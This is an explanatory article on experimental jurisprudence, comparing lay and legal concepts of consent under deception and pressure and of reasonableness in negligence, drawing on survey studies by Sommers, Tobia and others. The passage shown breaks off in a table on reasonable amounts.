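# Ordinary and legal concepts of consent, reasonableness, causation and intent, and how language models compare

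## What do these studies test, and why do ordinary concepts matter in law?

Experimental jurisprudence uses empirical methods, mostly survey experiments, to study questions of legal philosophy. Researchers write a short invented case (a vignette), ask people whether someone in it consented, acted reasonably, caused a harm or did harm intentionally, and compare the answers with what one would expect from the law or a legal theory. Most participants have no legal training. The lay concept is the one they apply when they use a word such as "consent" or "cause". Legal doctrine is the rules and tests that courts and statutes set for applying the same word as a legal term. The studies test how closely the lay concept matches legal doctrine, and which features of a case change people's answers.

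Surveys of ordinary concepts matter in law because many cases depend on words from ordinary speech. Tobia (2022), in *Experimental Jurisprudence*, notes that "reasonable" appears in over a third of modern published judicial decisions. The word helps determine negligence, the price in a contract that leaves the price open, and whether a killing is murder or manslaughter. Surveys would find little about some terms that lawyers invented. For example, hardly anyone outside the law has a concept of the parol evidence rule, which restricts the use of outside evidence to change a written contract.

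A word used in a statute or judgment may keep its everyday meaning, take on a more precise one, or lose its everyday meaning almost entirely. Where legislators leave "consent" undefined, jurors are likely to give it its everyday meaning. "Knowingly" has a more precise meaning in the Model Penal Code, the template for many American state criminal codes, than in conversation. Under the Code, someone causes a result knowingly if they are "practically certain" that it will follow. The legal meaning of "battery" is very different from a beating. As the legal scholar Sommers notes in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), an impostor who poses as a doctor and touches someone during a sham examination commits battery.

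Tobia uses the term "folk-law thesis" for the claim that ordinary concepts are central to legal ones. In its strong form, a legal concept is identical to its ordinary counterpart; in its weak form, the two share some features. The strong form seems doubtful for any term that a statute defines with some care. Most of the research needs only the weak form, and even where lawyers have heavily reworked a term, knowing the ordinary concept helps show what they added.

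### How lay concepts enter the law

Ordinary concepts enter the law most directly through juries. In April 2018 a Pennsylvania jury had to decide whether the entertainer Bill Cosby had committed aggravated indecent assault, which under the state's statute means penetration "without the complainant's consent". Less than two hours into their deliberations, the jurors asked the judge for the legal definition of consent, CNN (2018) reported. He said he could not answer and that "The jury will decide what consent means to them." CBS News' *Jury In Cosby Sex Assault Retrial Asks Judge To Define 'Consent'* reports his explanation that Pennsylvania law does not define the term and that the jurors already had the definitions of the charges, although the definition of the crime itself used the word "consent".

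Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 200. Duties of Judge and Jury* (2026), a standard instruction for criminal trials, jurors must follow the judge's definition of any word that has a special legal meaning and apply every other word in its "ordinary, everyday" sense. Jurors may still need ordinary concepts to apply a legal definition. Another of the council's criminal instructions (Judicial Council of California, 2024) defines "ordinary caution" as acting the way a "reasonably careful person" would in the same or a similar situation, which leaves jurors to decide what is reasonable.

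Judges also appeal to ordinary meaning. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 315. Interpretation* (2025), jurors in contract cases assume that the parties used words in their usual sense unless they find that the parties intended a special one. American "textualist" judges try to read statutes as an ordinary or reasonable reader would, and they have used dictionaries and, more recently, searches of large collections of text as evidence. These sources can conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025), an airplane would be a "vehicle" under many dictionary definitions, but common text-search methods suggest that the word's ordinary meaning excludes it.

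So some researchers ask people directly. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a person "carries a firearm" when the gun is in the locked glove compartment of his car. Tobia describes a later survey that put a similar case to laypeople, of whom 73% agreed that the conduct qualified for the mandatory penalties and 27% disagreed. This result gives the Court's reading only qualified support, because participants rated whether the penalties applied, and their answers may partly reflect what they think drug dealers with guns deserve rather than how they understand "carries." Tobia does not count the result as experimental jurisprudence. In his view, it works like a calculator, answering one dispute without adding much to our understanding of legal interpretation in general.

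Legal philosophers bring in lay concepts in a third way, by claiming to describe what everyone thinks. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose *Causation in the Law* (1959) remains foundational, took "the plain man's notions of causation" to be relevant to the law. On their account, the plain man separates causes from background conditions by contrasting abnormal events with normal ones, and free, intentional human actions with everything else. They did not survey laypeople to check this. Joseph Raz made a similar appeal in arguing that a legal system need not threaten anyone with sanctions. He imagined a society of angels with rules and institutions but no wish to disobey them, and wrote that "all" would recognize it as having a legal system. Miotto, Almeida and Struchiner asked laypeople about this society in 2023. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, 59% agreed with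 Raz and 35% did not, so most people shared his conclusion, but he was wrong that all would.

Whether the 35% should matter to a philosopher depends partly on what the theory describes. If it describes our shared concept of law, then evidence about what people think is evidence about its subject. If it describes law itself, regardless of what anyone thinks, the link is weaker. Donelson, in *Experimental Legal Philosophy*, sets out one version of the link, in which a theory carries an extra burden of proof if most people would reject it as false. Tobia gives a more mundane reason, taken from the philosopher Robert Cummins. People who do not share an intuition tend to drop out of the debate built on it, which makes the intuition look more widely shared than it is.

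Laypeople also encounter these concepts outside court, when they sign contracts, agree to operations or let police officers into their homes. Sommers argues that criminal law must give people fair notice in language they can understand, and that victims of fraud may never complain if they believe they gave up their rights by agreeing. These arguments don't settle whether the law should follow lay concepts.

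### How a vignette experiment works

In a hypothetical study with invented numbers, 200 people read about a café owner who mops the floor without putting out a warning sign, and a customer who slips. Each person is randomly assigned one of two versions of the story. The versions differ in a single sentence, which says either that most cafés in town put out a sign after mopping or that hardly any do. Everyone then rates how reasonable it was not to put out a sign, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The mean rating is 3.4 among the 100 people who read that signs are common and 4.2 among the 100 who read that they are rare.

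Random assignment lets a researcher interpret that gap of 0.8 points. Cautious people, and people who have themselves slipped in cafés, are as likely to land in one group as in the other, so such differences should roughly cancel out. That leaves the one sentence and chance as the main explanations for the gap. Suppose the ratings in each group have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the mean) of 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is then √(1.5²/100 + 1.5²/100), or about 0.21 points. The observed gap is nearly four times as large. If the sentence had no effect, fewer than one run of the experiment in a thousand would produce a gap at least this large.

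The result would support a claim about the lay concept, namely that what other cafés do affects whether people call an omission reasonable. It would be much weaker evidence of where people put the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable omissions. One mean is below the midpoint of the scale and the other is above it, but different labels on the scale might have moved both means without changing the difference between them. A jury also has to find the owner negligent or not, rather than give a rating, and the experiment doesn't establish which rating corresponds to negligence.

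The café study has a between-subjects design, so each participant sees only one version. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees both and can compare them. The choice of design can change the result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a 2023 study by Kneer and Skoczeń. In its scenario, the owner of a strawberry farm decides, after two years without floods, not to put up flood barriers around her workers' lodgings. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other it floods and a worker and his two children die. Participants estimated how likely a flood had been "from an objective point of view", which the ending ought not to affect. The ending made a fairly large difference to the estimates when each participant read only one, but no significant difference when participants read both side by side. A between-subjects study can thus detect an influence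 that people do not notice in themselves and might disown if they did. Whether such an influence is part of the concept or a mistake in applying it is disputed.

The vignettes are deliberately short. As Tobia says, few studies ask participants to imagine that they are jurors, and participants do not deliberate with anyone. Often they do not know that the question is related to law. This design suits studying how an ordinary concept works, but it is a poor way to predict a verdict. Even if a finding replicates, applying it to juries requires a further inference.

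### What a lay answer can be compared with

Whether ordinary people "depart from the law" depends on which standard they are compared with, since the standards can differ. The standard may be black-letter doctrine (the rules as set out in statutes and treatises), what courts do when they decide cases, what legal theorists say the concept is, or how lawyers and judges answer the same survey.

Consent obtained by deception is a good example. Courts have not consistently followed the formula they have repeated for well over a century, that "consent induced by fraud is no consent at all". Sommers calls this the canonical view and finds that theorists of very different politics support it, from libertarians to feminists. In 1888 New York's highest court upheld the kidnapping conviction of John De Leon, who had lured a young woman onto a steamship to Panama by promising her work as a governess,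 when he meant to put her in a brothel. Two years later a court in the same state considered the case of a young man who had boarded a ship to Mexico on the promise of railroad work at thirty-five American dollars a month, when the job paid one Mexican dollar. The court held that this was "a shabby trick, but not a crime". Modern law is inconsistent too. Posing as a meter reader to get into a house is trespass, yet a federal appeals court found no trespass when undercover reporters got into a clinic by posing as patients. In most American states, obtaining sex by deception is not rape.

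Someone who thinks a deceived person has still consented therefore disagrees with the formula and the theorists but agrees with a fair number of court judgments. Reporting only the disagreement would make lay opinion look odder than it is.

Judicial practice can also differ from statutory wording, independently of what laypeople think. In England and Wales, a person has the mental capacity to make a decision only if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate the decision. Lewis's *Competing Conceptual Inferences and the Limits of Experimental Jurisprudence* reports an analysis by Scott Kim and colleagues of 131 court cases from 2008 to 2018. Judges and expert witnesses used "understand" in eight different ways, including to mean remember, reason, and value or care. Seven of the eight overlapped with readings of "use or weigh", which is supposed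 to be a separate requirement. A researcher who wanted to compare laypeople's concept of understanding with "the legal concept" would first have to choose which legal meaning to use.

Legal theorists can disagree with trained lawyers as well as with the public. Lon Fuller held that a set of norms is not a legal system unless it meets eight procedural principles, such as that laws be public, stable and not retrospective. Donelson and Hannikainen surveyed laypeople and legal experts about these principles in 2020. A few of the principles had broad support, but according to Donelson, neither group broadly supported the whole set.

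Lawyers are the easiest group to use as a comparison, because they can answer the same survey questions on the same scale. However, they answer quickly, without briefs or precedents in front of them. Their answers are good evidence of how legal training affects judgment, but only indirect evidence of what the law is.

### Where the field came from

Tobia traces studies of this kind to 1910, when Sharp and Otto examined popular attitudes to retribution, and mentions a 1955 study that varied an offender's social class to see whether this changed how serious the crime seemed. The central early work is Paul Robinson and John Darley's *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), which compared lay intuitions with criminal law across many scenarios. Robinson and Darley thought the comparison mattered in practice because a criminal code that strays too far from the community's views loses moral credibility,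 which makes some people less willing to obey it. In the 2000s philosophers began using similar surveys to test their own claims about concepts such as intention, and called this experimental philosophy. Legal scholars then took up the approach. The term "experimental jurisprudence" referred in the 1930s to the scientific study of how laws affect behaviour, and the legal theorist Lawrence Solum first used it in its present sense in a 2014 article. Since then the work has spread well beyond crime, to contracts, torts and the interpretation of statutes, and to samples from many countries.

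Language models learn words such as "consent" and "cause" from both everyday and legal writing, so their answers could follow either usage or a blend of the two. Judges have begun to consult these models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 2024 concurring opinion in a federal appeals court that cited ChatGPT in interpreting a legal text.

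## Do people think a deceived person has consented?

Consent makes some otherwise wrongful acts permissible. A surgeon who operates on a patient without consent commits battery. The dominant account in legal scholarship and moral philosophy is that consent has this power because it expresses a person's autonomous will, so it counts only if given freely, competently and knowingly. Threats undermine freedom, heavy drinking or dementia undermines competence, and lies undermine knowledge. This reasoning underlies the canonical view that Sommers describes, under which a lie defeats consent only if it is material, meaning that it concerned something that mattered to the deceived person's decision.

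To find out whether laypeople agree, Sommers wrote cases that few theorists would dispute. In each, someone has a "deal breaker", a condition without which they would refuse. The other party knows this and lies about whether the condition is met, and the person agrees. She left out omissions, exaggerations and broken promises, which raise harder questions. Her participants were American adults surveyed online, and most read a single case.

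### Lies about insurance, marriage and termites

Marvin is considering elective ankle surgery and would refuse it if he had to pay for it. His doctor tells him that his insurance will cover it, knowing that it will not, and Marvin says yes. Sommers asked 97 people whether Marvin had consented, and they answered on a slider from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("Very much"). The mean answer was 66.6, with 66% of participants above the midpoint and 35% at the maximum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the 66% as having "affirmed" that Marvin consented, which is a little strong because they only had to lean towards consent to be counted.

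Sommers ran about twenty cases like this one, and the mean fell below the midpoint in only one of them. A selection:

| Who lies, and about what | Participants | Mean consent rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A man tells a woman he is not married, to get sex | 100 | 77.2 |
| A man hides from a woman that he is bisexual, to get sex | 50 | 89.6 |
| A man hides his criminal record from a woman, to get sex | 54 | 62.0 |
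| A man hides that he has HIV, and the woman contracts it | 52 | 49.4 |
| A man hides that he has HIV, and the woman does not contract it | 48 | 53.5 |
| A surgeon says that insurance will pay | 97 | 66.6 |
| Police say they are looking for drugs, when they want guns | 58 | 82.5 |
| A researcher misstates the purpose of a brain-scan study | 51 | 72.6 |
| A seller tells homebuyers that there are no termites | 48 | 73.3 |

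The samples are small, but Sommers repeated five of the cases, one each on sex, surgery, a police search, research and a house sale, with a nationally representative sample of 231 people. Most respondents again saw consent in all five, and the ratings did not differ significantly between cases. It is less certain how far the pattern holds outside the United States. Sommers is also an author of most of the follow-up work, so replications by other groups would be very useful.

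Participants judged the liars harshly. Those who read about the man who hid his marriage gave him 13 out of 100 for likeability and 85 for the wrongness of what he did. Whether the woman contracted HIV had no significant effect on the ratings. In a variant of the police search, the officers came across either child pornography or a bootleg recording of a Broadway musical. Participants thought far worse of the man with the child pornography, but rated the two men's consent to the search about the same.

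The HIV case was meant to find the limit, but people still divided roughly in half. 60% said the encounter was not rape. Some wrote that the man had committed a different crime, such as assault or attempted murder, but that the woman had agreed to sex.

### Did participants only mean that the person said yes?

A deceived person still agrees. The legal theorist Peter Westen distinguishes factual consent, which is going along with what someone proposes, from legal consent, which makes the act permissible. In 1992, a Texas grand jury declined to indict an intruder for rape after he attacked a woman at knifepoint and she agreed to submit if he wore a condom, apparently because several members thought she had consented. Westen suggests they may have meant factual consent. If Sommers's participants also meant factual consent, her results would provide little evidence about what they think makes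 an act permissible.

Sommers tested this by comparing a lie with a threat. Kevin wants to sleep with Ann, who does not sleep with married men. In one version he lies about being married, and in the other he threatens to spread an embarrassing secret of hers. People in a pilot study had rated the two tactics about equally wrong. Ann goes along in both versions, so anyone who took "consent" to mean factual consent should have given both high ratings. Among the 111 participants, the mean consent rating was 75.7 for the lie and 31.4 for the threat. Sommers then repeated the comparison with 151 new participants and added a third version, in which Kevin buys Ann drinks until she can hardly stand. On a 7-point scale for whether the sex was consensual, the means were 5.46 for the lie, 3.92 for the drinks and 3.15 for the threat.

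The first group also rated whether Ann "freely chose" to have sex, giving 83 out of 100 for the lie and 30 for the threat. For whether she "gave permission", they gave 82 and 57. In the threat case, the consent rating was almost the same as the free-choice rating and well below the permission rating, which is good evidence that participants took consent to be more than going along. Many explained that the deceived Ann could have said no, whereas the blackmailed Ann had no real choice.

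Another experiment tested whether agreement obtained by a lie makes the act seem less wrong. Sophia is about to have ankle surgery under general anaesthesia, and her surgeon offers to fix a bunion on her other foot during the same operation. She wants this only if her insurance pays. In one version, the surgeon truthfully tells her that it won't, she refuses, and he fixes the bunion anyway. In the other, he falsely says it will, and she agrees. The 101 participants, who each read one version, rated her consent at 7.7 out of 100 when she had refused and 42.1 when the surgeon had lied. They also thought he deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes when he had lied (5.04 versus 6.18 out of 7). A parallel case about sex produced similar results.

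Sommers concludes that agreement has moral weight for people even when a lie produced it. The differences between the two versions support this conclusion, but the ratings themselves fit less well with her broader claim that most people think deception is compatible with consent. Sophia's rating of 42 is below the midpoint, although her surgeon told the same lie as Marvin's. Participants also read that battery means touching someone intentionally without authorization, and then said how they would vote as jurors. In the version with the lie, 60% would have found that the surgeon committed battery, compared with 69% when Sophia had refused. That difference was not statistically significant, but with about fifty people in each group, only a large difference would have been. So once people had a definition to apply, most reached the result tort law calls for.

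### Why some lies defeat consent and others do not

Many participants blamed the victims, writing, for example, that Marvin should have phoned his insurer. Sommers doubts that blame explains the results, because one could as easily blame Ann for telling Kevin her secret or for getting drunk, and participants saw much less consent in those cases. Another possible explanation is that people equate consent with wholehearted wanting. The deceived Ann wants to sleep with Kevin at the time, but the blackmailed Ann does not.

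An impersonation case is evidence against this idea. Alexandra spends the night with Mike, and in the morning he goes out for coffee. His identical twin gets into bed, pretends to be Mike and asks if she wants to have sex. She says yes, and wants it wholeheartedly. Yet participants rated her consent at only 25.9 out of 100, compared with 45.6 when a man had lied about having HIV and 78.6 when he had lied about being married. When asked to rate how far each case was rape, they gave the impersonation 73 out of 100 and the lie about marriage 5.

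People might see little consent here because most of us care enormously whom we sleep with, which would make the twin's lie especially material. Or the reason might be that the partner's identity is part of what the act is. Sommers calls a lie essential if it concerns what the act or thing agreed to fundamentally is. The twin's lie is both highly material and essential, so his case can't show which explanation is right. Sommers therefore wrote three stories that separate the two explanations and randomly assigned 604 people to read one version of one story.

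In the purchase story, Steve needs to spend $1,000 at a store to earn a free trip to Europe. He has almost reached that amount, so he orders a $50 toy to donate to a toy drive. In the material version, the salesperson falsely tells him the order earns points towards the trip. In the essential version, the salesperson tells him he is getting a bicycle, but he receives a camera.

Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which tests language models on the same story, reports the human means. Participants thought the lie about points mattered more to Steve than the lie about the toy (6.31 against 5.46 out of 7), but they saw more consent after the lie about points (4.72 against 3.68). The canonical view implies the reverse, because the lie that mattered more to his decision should undermine his consent more.

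The other two stories gave the same result. Brett volunteers as a patient for a medical class because he wants the students to learn something. People thought his consent was weaker when the professor promised to examine his abdomen but examined his ears than when the professor lied about whether the students would learn anything new. In the third story, a tattoo artist lies either about which language a tattoo is in or about which part of the body a local religious group considers offensive to tattoo. The gap in consent did not differ significantly among the three stories.

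Sommers argues that the ordinary concept of consent includes a fixed standard for which features of an activity a person must know about to consent, so it hardly matters that Steve himself cares more about the points than about the toy. She finds this troubling because most theorists think the purpose of consent is to let people decide for themselves what matters.

The purchase story is better evidence of which lie undermines consent more than of how much consent remains after each. The two mean consent ratings fall on either side of the scale's midpoint of 4, so participants did not think the lie about points left Steve's consent fully intact. On a more modest reading of the result, participants may have thought that Steve's consent was perfectly good but did not cover the camera, since he had agreed to buy a bicycle. In the other version, he got the toy he had ordered. On this reading,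 people are judging what the agreement covered, without relying on any theory of essences.

This does not explain why Sommers's participants apparently treated the partner's identity, but not his marriage, as part of what a person agrees to. The philosophers Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum, by contrast, argue that a woman who refuses to sleep with men in relationships has agreed only to sex with a man who is not in one, so sex with a man who lies about being single is not what she agreed to.

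Calling some lies "essential" can't provide that account if the only way to identify them is to see which lies defeat consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looked for an independent measure in two linguistic tests that cognitive scientists use to study how people represent actions. The "by" test uses the fact that some descriptions of an act sound right only in one order. We turn on a light by flipping a switch, but we do not flip a switch by turning on a light. The other test asks what someone is "basically doing". Only the "by" test predicted people's judgments of consent, which is some evidence that these judgments follow the way people mentally divide up actions. Since two plausible ways of measuring "the essence of the act" give different answers, the phrase is too loose to make predictions with.

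Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, tested whether people share theorists' usual view that valid consent requires a person to exercise autonomy. Someone can have the capacity to decide autonomously and fail to use it, for example by deciding irrationally or against their own values. In cases about sex, medicine and police entry, participants were less likely to see consent as valid when the person lacked this capacity, but not when the person had it and failed to use it. A second study found the same with specific incapacities. In a third, whether participants saw the consent as valid affected what rights and obligations they thought third parties had, even when the act itself was morally wrong.

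This helps explain why people judge drunkenness and deception differently. The drunk Ann has temporarily lost the ability to decide, while the deceived Ann still has it but is using it on false information. The distinction fits blackmail less well, since a frightened person may reason clearly, and it does not explain the twin case. For consent, laypeople seem to require that a person be able to decide, be somewhat free from threats, and know basically what the act is, but not that they know everything that would have changed their mind.

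### Fraud in the factum, fraud in the inducement and rape by deception

Lawyers have long drawn a similar distinction. Fraud in the factum is deception about the act itself, as when a man passes off sex as a medical procedure. Fraud in the inducement is deception about a reason for agreeing to the act, as when he lies about which college he attended. Under the traditional common-law rule for rape, only fraud in the factum defeats consent. Scholars have criticized the rule for decades, mainly because whether a lie concerns "the act itself" depends on how one describes the act. For example, a man who hides his HIV infection has deceived his partner about the act if it is described as "sex with an infected man", but not if it is described as "sex".

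An Arizona statute applies when someone intentionally deceives a victim "as to the nature of the act". Sommers warns against using such vague language to criminalize the fraudulent transmission of disease, because many of her participants thought the nature of the act was sex, which the woman had knowingly agreed to.

The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld called the problem the riddle of rape by deception. Dougherty (2013), in *No Way Around Consent*, summarizes the argument roughly as follows. A material lie defeats consent elsewhere in the law, and it would be arbitrary to make an exception for sex. If rape is sex without valid consent, then someone who gets sex by falsely claiming to have gone to Yale has committed rape, provided that the other person would not otherwise have agreed. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. So either we treat everyday sexual deception as a serious crime, or we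 give up the idea that rape law protects sexual autonomy.

Rubenfeld gives up the idea and argues instead that rape, like slavery and torture, violates a right to "self-possession", meaning physical control over one's own body. In his view, a deceived person keeps that control, so sex obtained by deception isn't rape, and the old requirement that rape involve force is defensible.

Dougherty replies that this principle still relies on consent. Some people willingly give up physical control during sex, for instance by letting a partner tie them up, and Rubenfeld agrees that this is permissible if they consent to it. Suppose that Jones lets Smith tie her up only because Smith has lied about going to Yale. On Rubenfeld's own premises, the lie defeats her consent to losing control, so the encounter becomes rape once Smith ties her up. It is hard to see why being tied up should make that difference.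 Dougherty also points to Raymond Mitchell, who posed as women's partners on the telephone and persuaded them to wait for him in bed, blindfolded. The women kept physical control of their bodies, so what Mitchell did does not violate Rubenfeld's principle. Dougherty would instead punish sex obtained by material deception, perhaps as a lesser offence than forcible rape.

Sommers rejects a premise that Rubenfeld and Dougherty share. She thinks sex by deception does not seem like rape because it seems consensual, and that people's reactions to deception in surgery and house sales, where rape is not at issue, support this explanation. If she is right, the intuition that sex by deception is not rape does not support a force requirement. Her explanation looks better supported than Rubenfeld's, because participants saw little consent in the blackmail and twin cases even though neither involved physical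 force. It does not answer Dougherty, who can accept all her findings and reply that most people are wrong about what consent requires.

Her explanation looks better supported than Rubenfeld's, because participants saw little consent in the blackmail and twin cases, even though those also involved no physical force. But Dougherty could accept all her results and still argue that most people are wrong about what consent requires.

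How far laypeople's views differ from the law therefore depends on the area of law. On sex by deception, participants distinguished between lies much as criminal courts mostly have. Courts in most American states do not treat sex obtained by a lie about marriage as rape, while Idaho, Nebraska, England and Canada are among the places that criminalize impersonating someone's partner.

Courts disagree about whether deception invalidates consent to a police search. In 2011, a federal appeals court held that officers had misled a man so badly about what they were looking for that his consent was invalid. In 2017, another federal appeals court upheld a search by officers who had got into a suspect's home by pretending to follow up a burglary report. Sommers based her search case on the 2011 decision, and her participants gave it 82.5 out of 100 for consent.

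Participants were more lenient than the law on surgery and research, where doctors and investigators have firm duties to tell the truth, but stricter on blackmail. In most American states, getting sex by threatening to reveal a secret is not rape. Yet when asked whether Kevin had raped Ann, participants rated the blackmail case 4.17 out of 7, compared with 1.84 for the lie about marriage.

### Contracts and fine print

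Contract law treats fraud differently from criminal law. If a seller's deliberate lie leads a buyer to sign, and the buyer was justified in relying on it, the contract is voidable, which means that it stands unless the buyer chooses to cancel it. Saying that the buyers of the termite-ridden house "consented to the purchase" therefore does not clearly contradict contract law, since they did make an agreement and might even choose to keep the house. A better test of whether people disagree with contract law is whether they think the buyers can cancel the purchase.

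Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) asked questions of this kind in four studies, reported in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*. In their cases, a seller lies about a product or service, and the customer signs an unread contract that contradicts the lie. In one case, which Arbel describes, a customer hears from the seller and reads on a flyer that there are no fees, then discovers a $2.99 charge on every payment that only the fine print mentions. Participants rated how far he had consented to the fee, how fair it was and how likely a court would be to enforce it.

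Laypeople saw more consent than legally trained respondents did and thought enforcement more likely. The two groups did not differ significantly on fairness. Both gave enforcement the highest rating, followed by consent and then fairness. The samples were small, with 56 laypeople and 92 legally trained respondents. Arbel describes the trained group as coming from Harvard and Yale law schools in one place and as clerks in California courts in another. The difference could matter because law students and people who work in courts may have different expectations about enforcement.

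Furth-Matzkin and Sommers describe the lay belief that such terms are binding as a mistake. Arbel is less sure about the $2.99 fee, since some courts might not regard the practice as deceptive. Across the studies, whether the seller had lied made little difference to whether laypeople thought the contract would or should be enforced. This is stronger evidence that lay views depart from the law, because a settled rule of contract law directly addresses that question.

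Fine print also made participants less inclined to take legal action, complain or warn others about a company that had committed fraud. Telling them about consumer protection laws against deception changed their views of these contracts, but did not fully remove the belief that the written terms are final. A dishonest seller can therefore benefit from a clause that nobody reads before signing, if customers read it later and conclude that they have no case.

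Other research suggests that people attach weight to the formalities of a contract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2015) found that participants tended to see signing privately as more binding than informally telling the other party that they agreed. Under the usual doctrine, a communicated offer and acceptance are enough to form a contract.

### Agreeing under pressure

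Laypeople and canonical theorists agree that a threat undermines consent when a vignette states the threat outright. Pressure in real life is often harder to see. For example, American police may search without a warrant if a person voluntarily agrees, and a judge who was not there may later have to decide how voluntary the agreement was.

In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and the psychologist Vanessa Bohns studied how well observers make this kind of judgment. An experimenter asked laboratory participants to unlock their phones and hand them over to be searched in another room. In the first study, 100 of 103 people did so. A separate group only imagined the request, and most of them thought a reasonable person would refuse. They also expected to feel freer to refuse than the people who were actually asked reported feeling. In a second study, telling people explicitly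 that they could say no did not significantly reduce compliance.

The experimenter had none of a police officer's authority, so the study may well understate the pressure that a suspect feels. The study is weaker evidence about how judges decide, since they hear testimony about the particular encounter and know the case law. Bohns has since argued for a psychological definition of consent that includes whether people feel able to refuse or walk away. She thinks legal scholars and philosophers have largely ignored this question, according to Medical Xpress' *It's time to change the study of consent, says researcher* (2021). If observers routinely miss this kind of pressure, they can share the canonical view of coercion and still find consent where the person felt unable to refuse.

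## What do people mean when they call conduct reasonable?

Someone who injures another person by accident usually has to pay compensation only if he was negligent, meaning that he took less care than a reasonable person would have in the same circumstances. Many lawyers trace this standard to an English case of 1837, *Vaughan v. Menlove*. Menlove had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned down. He argued that he had done his best, given his limited abilities. The court still held him to the caution of a man of "ordinary prudence".

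American courts still mostly ignore a defendant's personal limits. They make allowances for children and people with physical disabilities, and they hold experts to a higher standard, but they generally make no allowance for cognitive disability. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) describes a 1996 Wisconsin case in which the court applied the ordinary standard to a teenage girl who functioned at the cognitive level of a preschooler.

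None of this establishes how much care is enough, and jurors get little help deciding. Delaware's standard instruction, which Jaeger considers typical, defines negligence as "the lack of ordinary care" and has jurors compare the defendant with a "reasonably prudent and careful person".

### Four accounts of the reasonable person

On the simplest account, reasonable care is the care that most people take. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that life in society requires "a certain average of conduct", and many scholars have read him as equating the reasonable with the average. This standard is practical because jurors know roughly how their neighbours behave. But it also implies that if most drivers speed on a certain road, a driver who speeds there and hits a child has driven reasonably.

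On the economic account, whether conduct is reasonable depends on the burden of a precaution and the expected loss it would prevent, not on what other people do. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed the Hand formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident that it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

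One of Jaeger's invented cases, an updated *Menlove*, shows how the formula works. A farm decides not to buy a hay-drying machine, and that decision adds one percentage point to the risk of a fire that would do $5,000,000 of damage. The expected loss is 0.01 × $5,000,000, or $50,000. The farm is therefore negligent if the machine costs $25,000 but not if it costs $75,000, even though the fire has destroyed the neighbour's barns. The judge and scholar Richard Posner argued that the rules of negligence largely follow this logic. Critics object that the formula treats the farm's savings and the neighbour's barns as though they belonged to one person, who could sensibly trade one for the other.

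A third group of theorists think that the reasonable person does what is morally right. Some derive this from respect for other people's equal freedom, others from an ethic of care or from the virtues. These theories can easily condemn a bad custom. They have more trouble with provocation in criminal law. A killing may count as manslaughter instead of murder if the victim's provocation would have made a reasonable person lose self-control, but a morally ideal person does not kill when provoked.

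Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, uses the provocation rule to argue for a hybrid account, in which "reasonable" reflects both what people usually do and what they ideally would do. The rule makes sense only because ordinary people sometimes do lose control, yet the law does not accept every provocation that commonly leads to violence as an excuse. Tobia reads Holmes's phrase "ideal average prudent man" as expressing a hybrid view too. One could apply the account by starting from the ideal and relaxing it, starting from the average and raising it, or treating both as evidence in every case. Tobia does not choose between these versions, which makes the account hard to refute.

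### What negligence law requires

Hand had written the leading opinion on custom fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings, and the barges they were towing sank. Although few tug operators carried radios at the time, Hand held these operators liable. He accepted that "in most cases reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence", but wrote that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting new devices, and that the courts must have the final say.

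The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, takes the same position. Following a custom is evidence of reasonable care and departing from it is evidence against it, but neither is conclusive. The *Restatement* also lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the "primary factors" in judging care. These are the three terms of the Hand formula, but the rule itself does not require multiplying the first two and comparing the result with the third.

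Scholars disagree about how much authority the Hand formula has. Stephen Gilles says that judicial opinions in a majority of states recognize it. Benjamin Zipursky replies that none of the fifty states defines negligence by the formula, and Richard Wright adds that standard jury instructions almost never include it. All three could be right, because appellate judges may reason about costs and benefits while trial judges tell juries only about ordinary care. Jurors who ignore the formula are therefore usually not disobeying their instructions.

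Law professors give custom more support than efficiency. Martínez and Tobia asked more than 600 of them which considerations should generally inform legal judgments of what is reasonable. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues report in *The Nature of Reasonableness* that 84% accepted or leaned towards what is ordinary or customary, 70% what is good (for example, just or fair) and 40% what is efficient. Over half chose both custom and goodness.

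Not every court would consider survey findings relevant. In a 2014 UK Supreme Court judgment, Lord Reed discussed the "man on the Clapham omnibus", the traditional English name for the reasonable person. He wrote that evidence from actual passengers about how they would have acted would be "beside the point".

### Reasonable amounts fall between average and ideal amounts

Tobia tested the hybrid account by asking people to estimate amounts. His method came from the psychologists Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, who had found that people's estimates of a "normal" amount, such as hours of television a day, tend to fall between the average and the ideal. In his main experiment, 217 Americans recruited online answered thirteen questions based on legal disputes. One group estimated the average amount, another the ideal amount and a third the reasonable amount. A fourth group estimated the "legally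 reasonable" amount after reading a passage that asked them to imagine being on a jury.

| Quantity | Average | Reasonable | Legally reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 11.0 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Days to accept a contract with no deadline | 14.7 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| Interest rate on a loan (%) | 9.2 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Loud events a year near a quiet neighbourhood | 29.9 | 16.1 | 13.2 | 10.5 |
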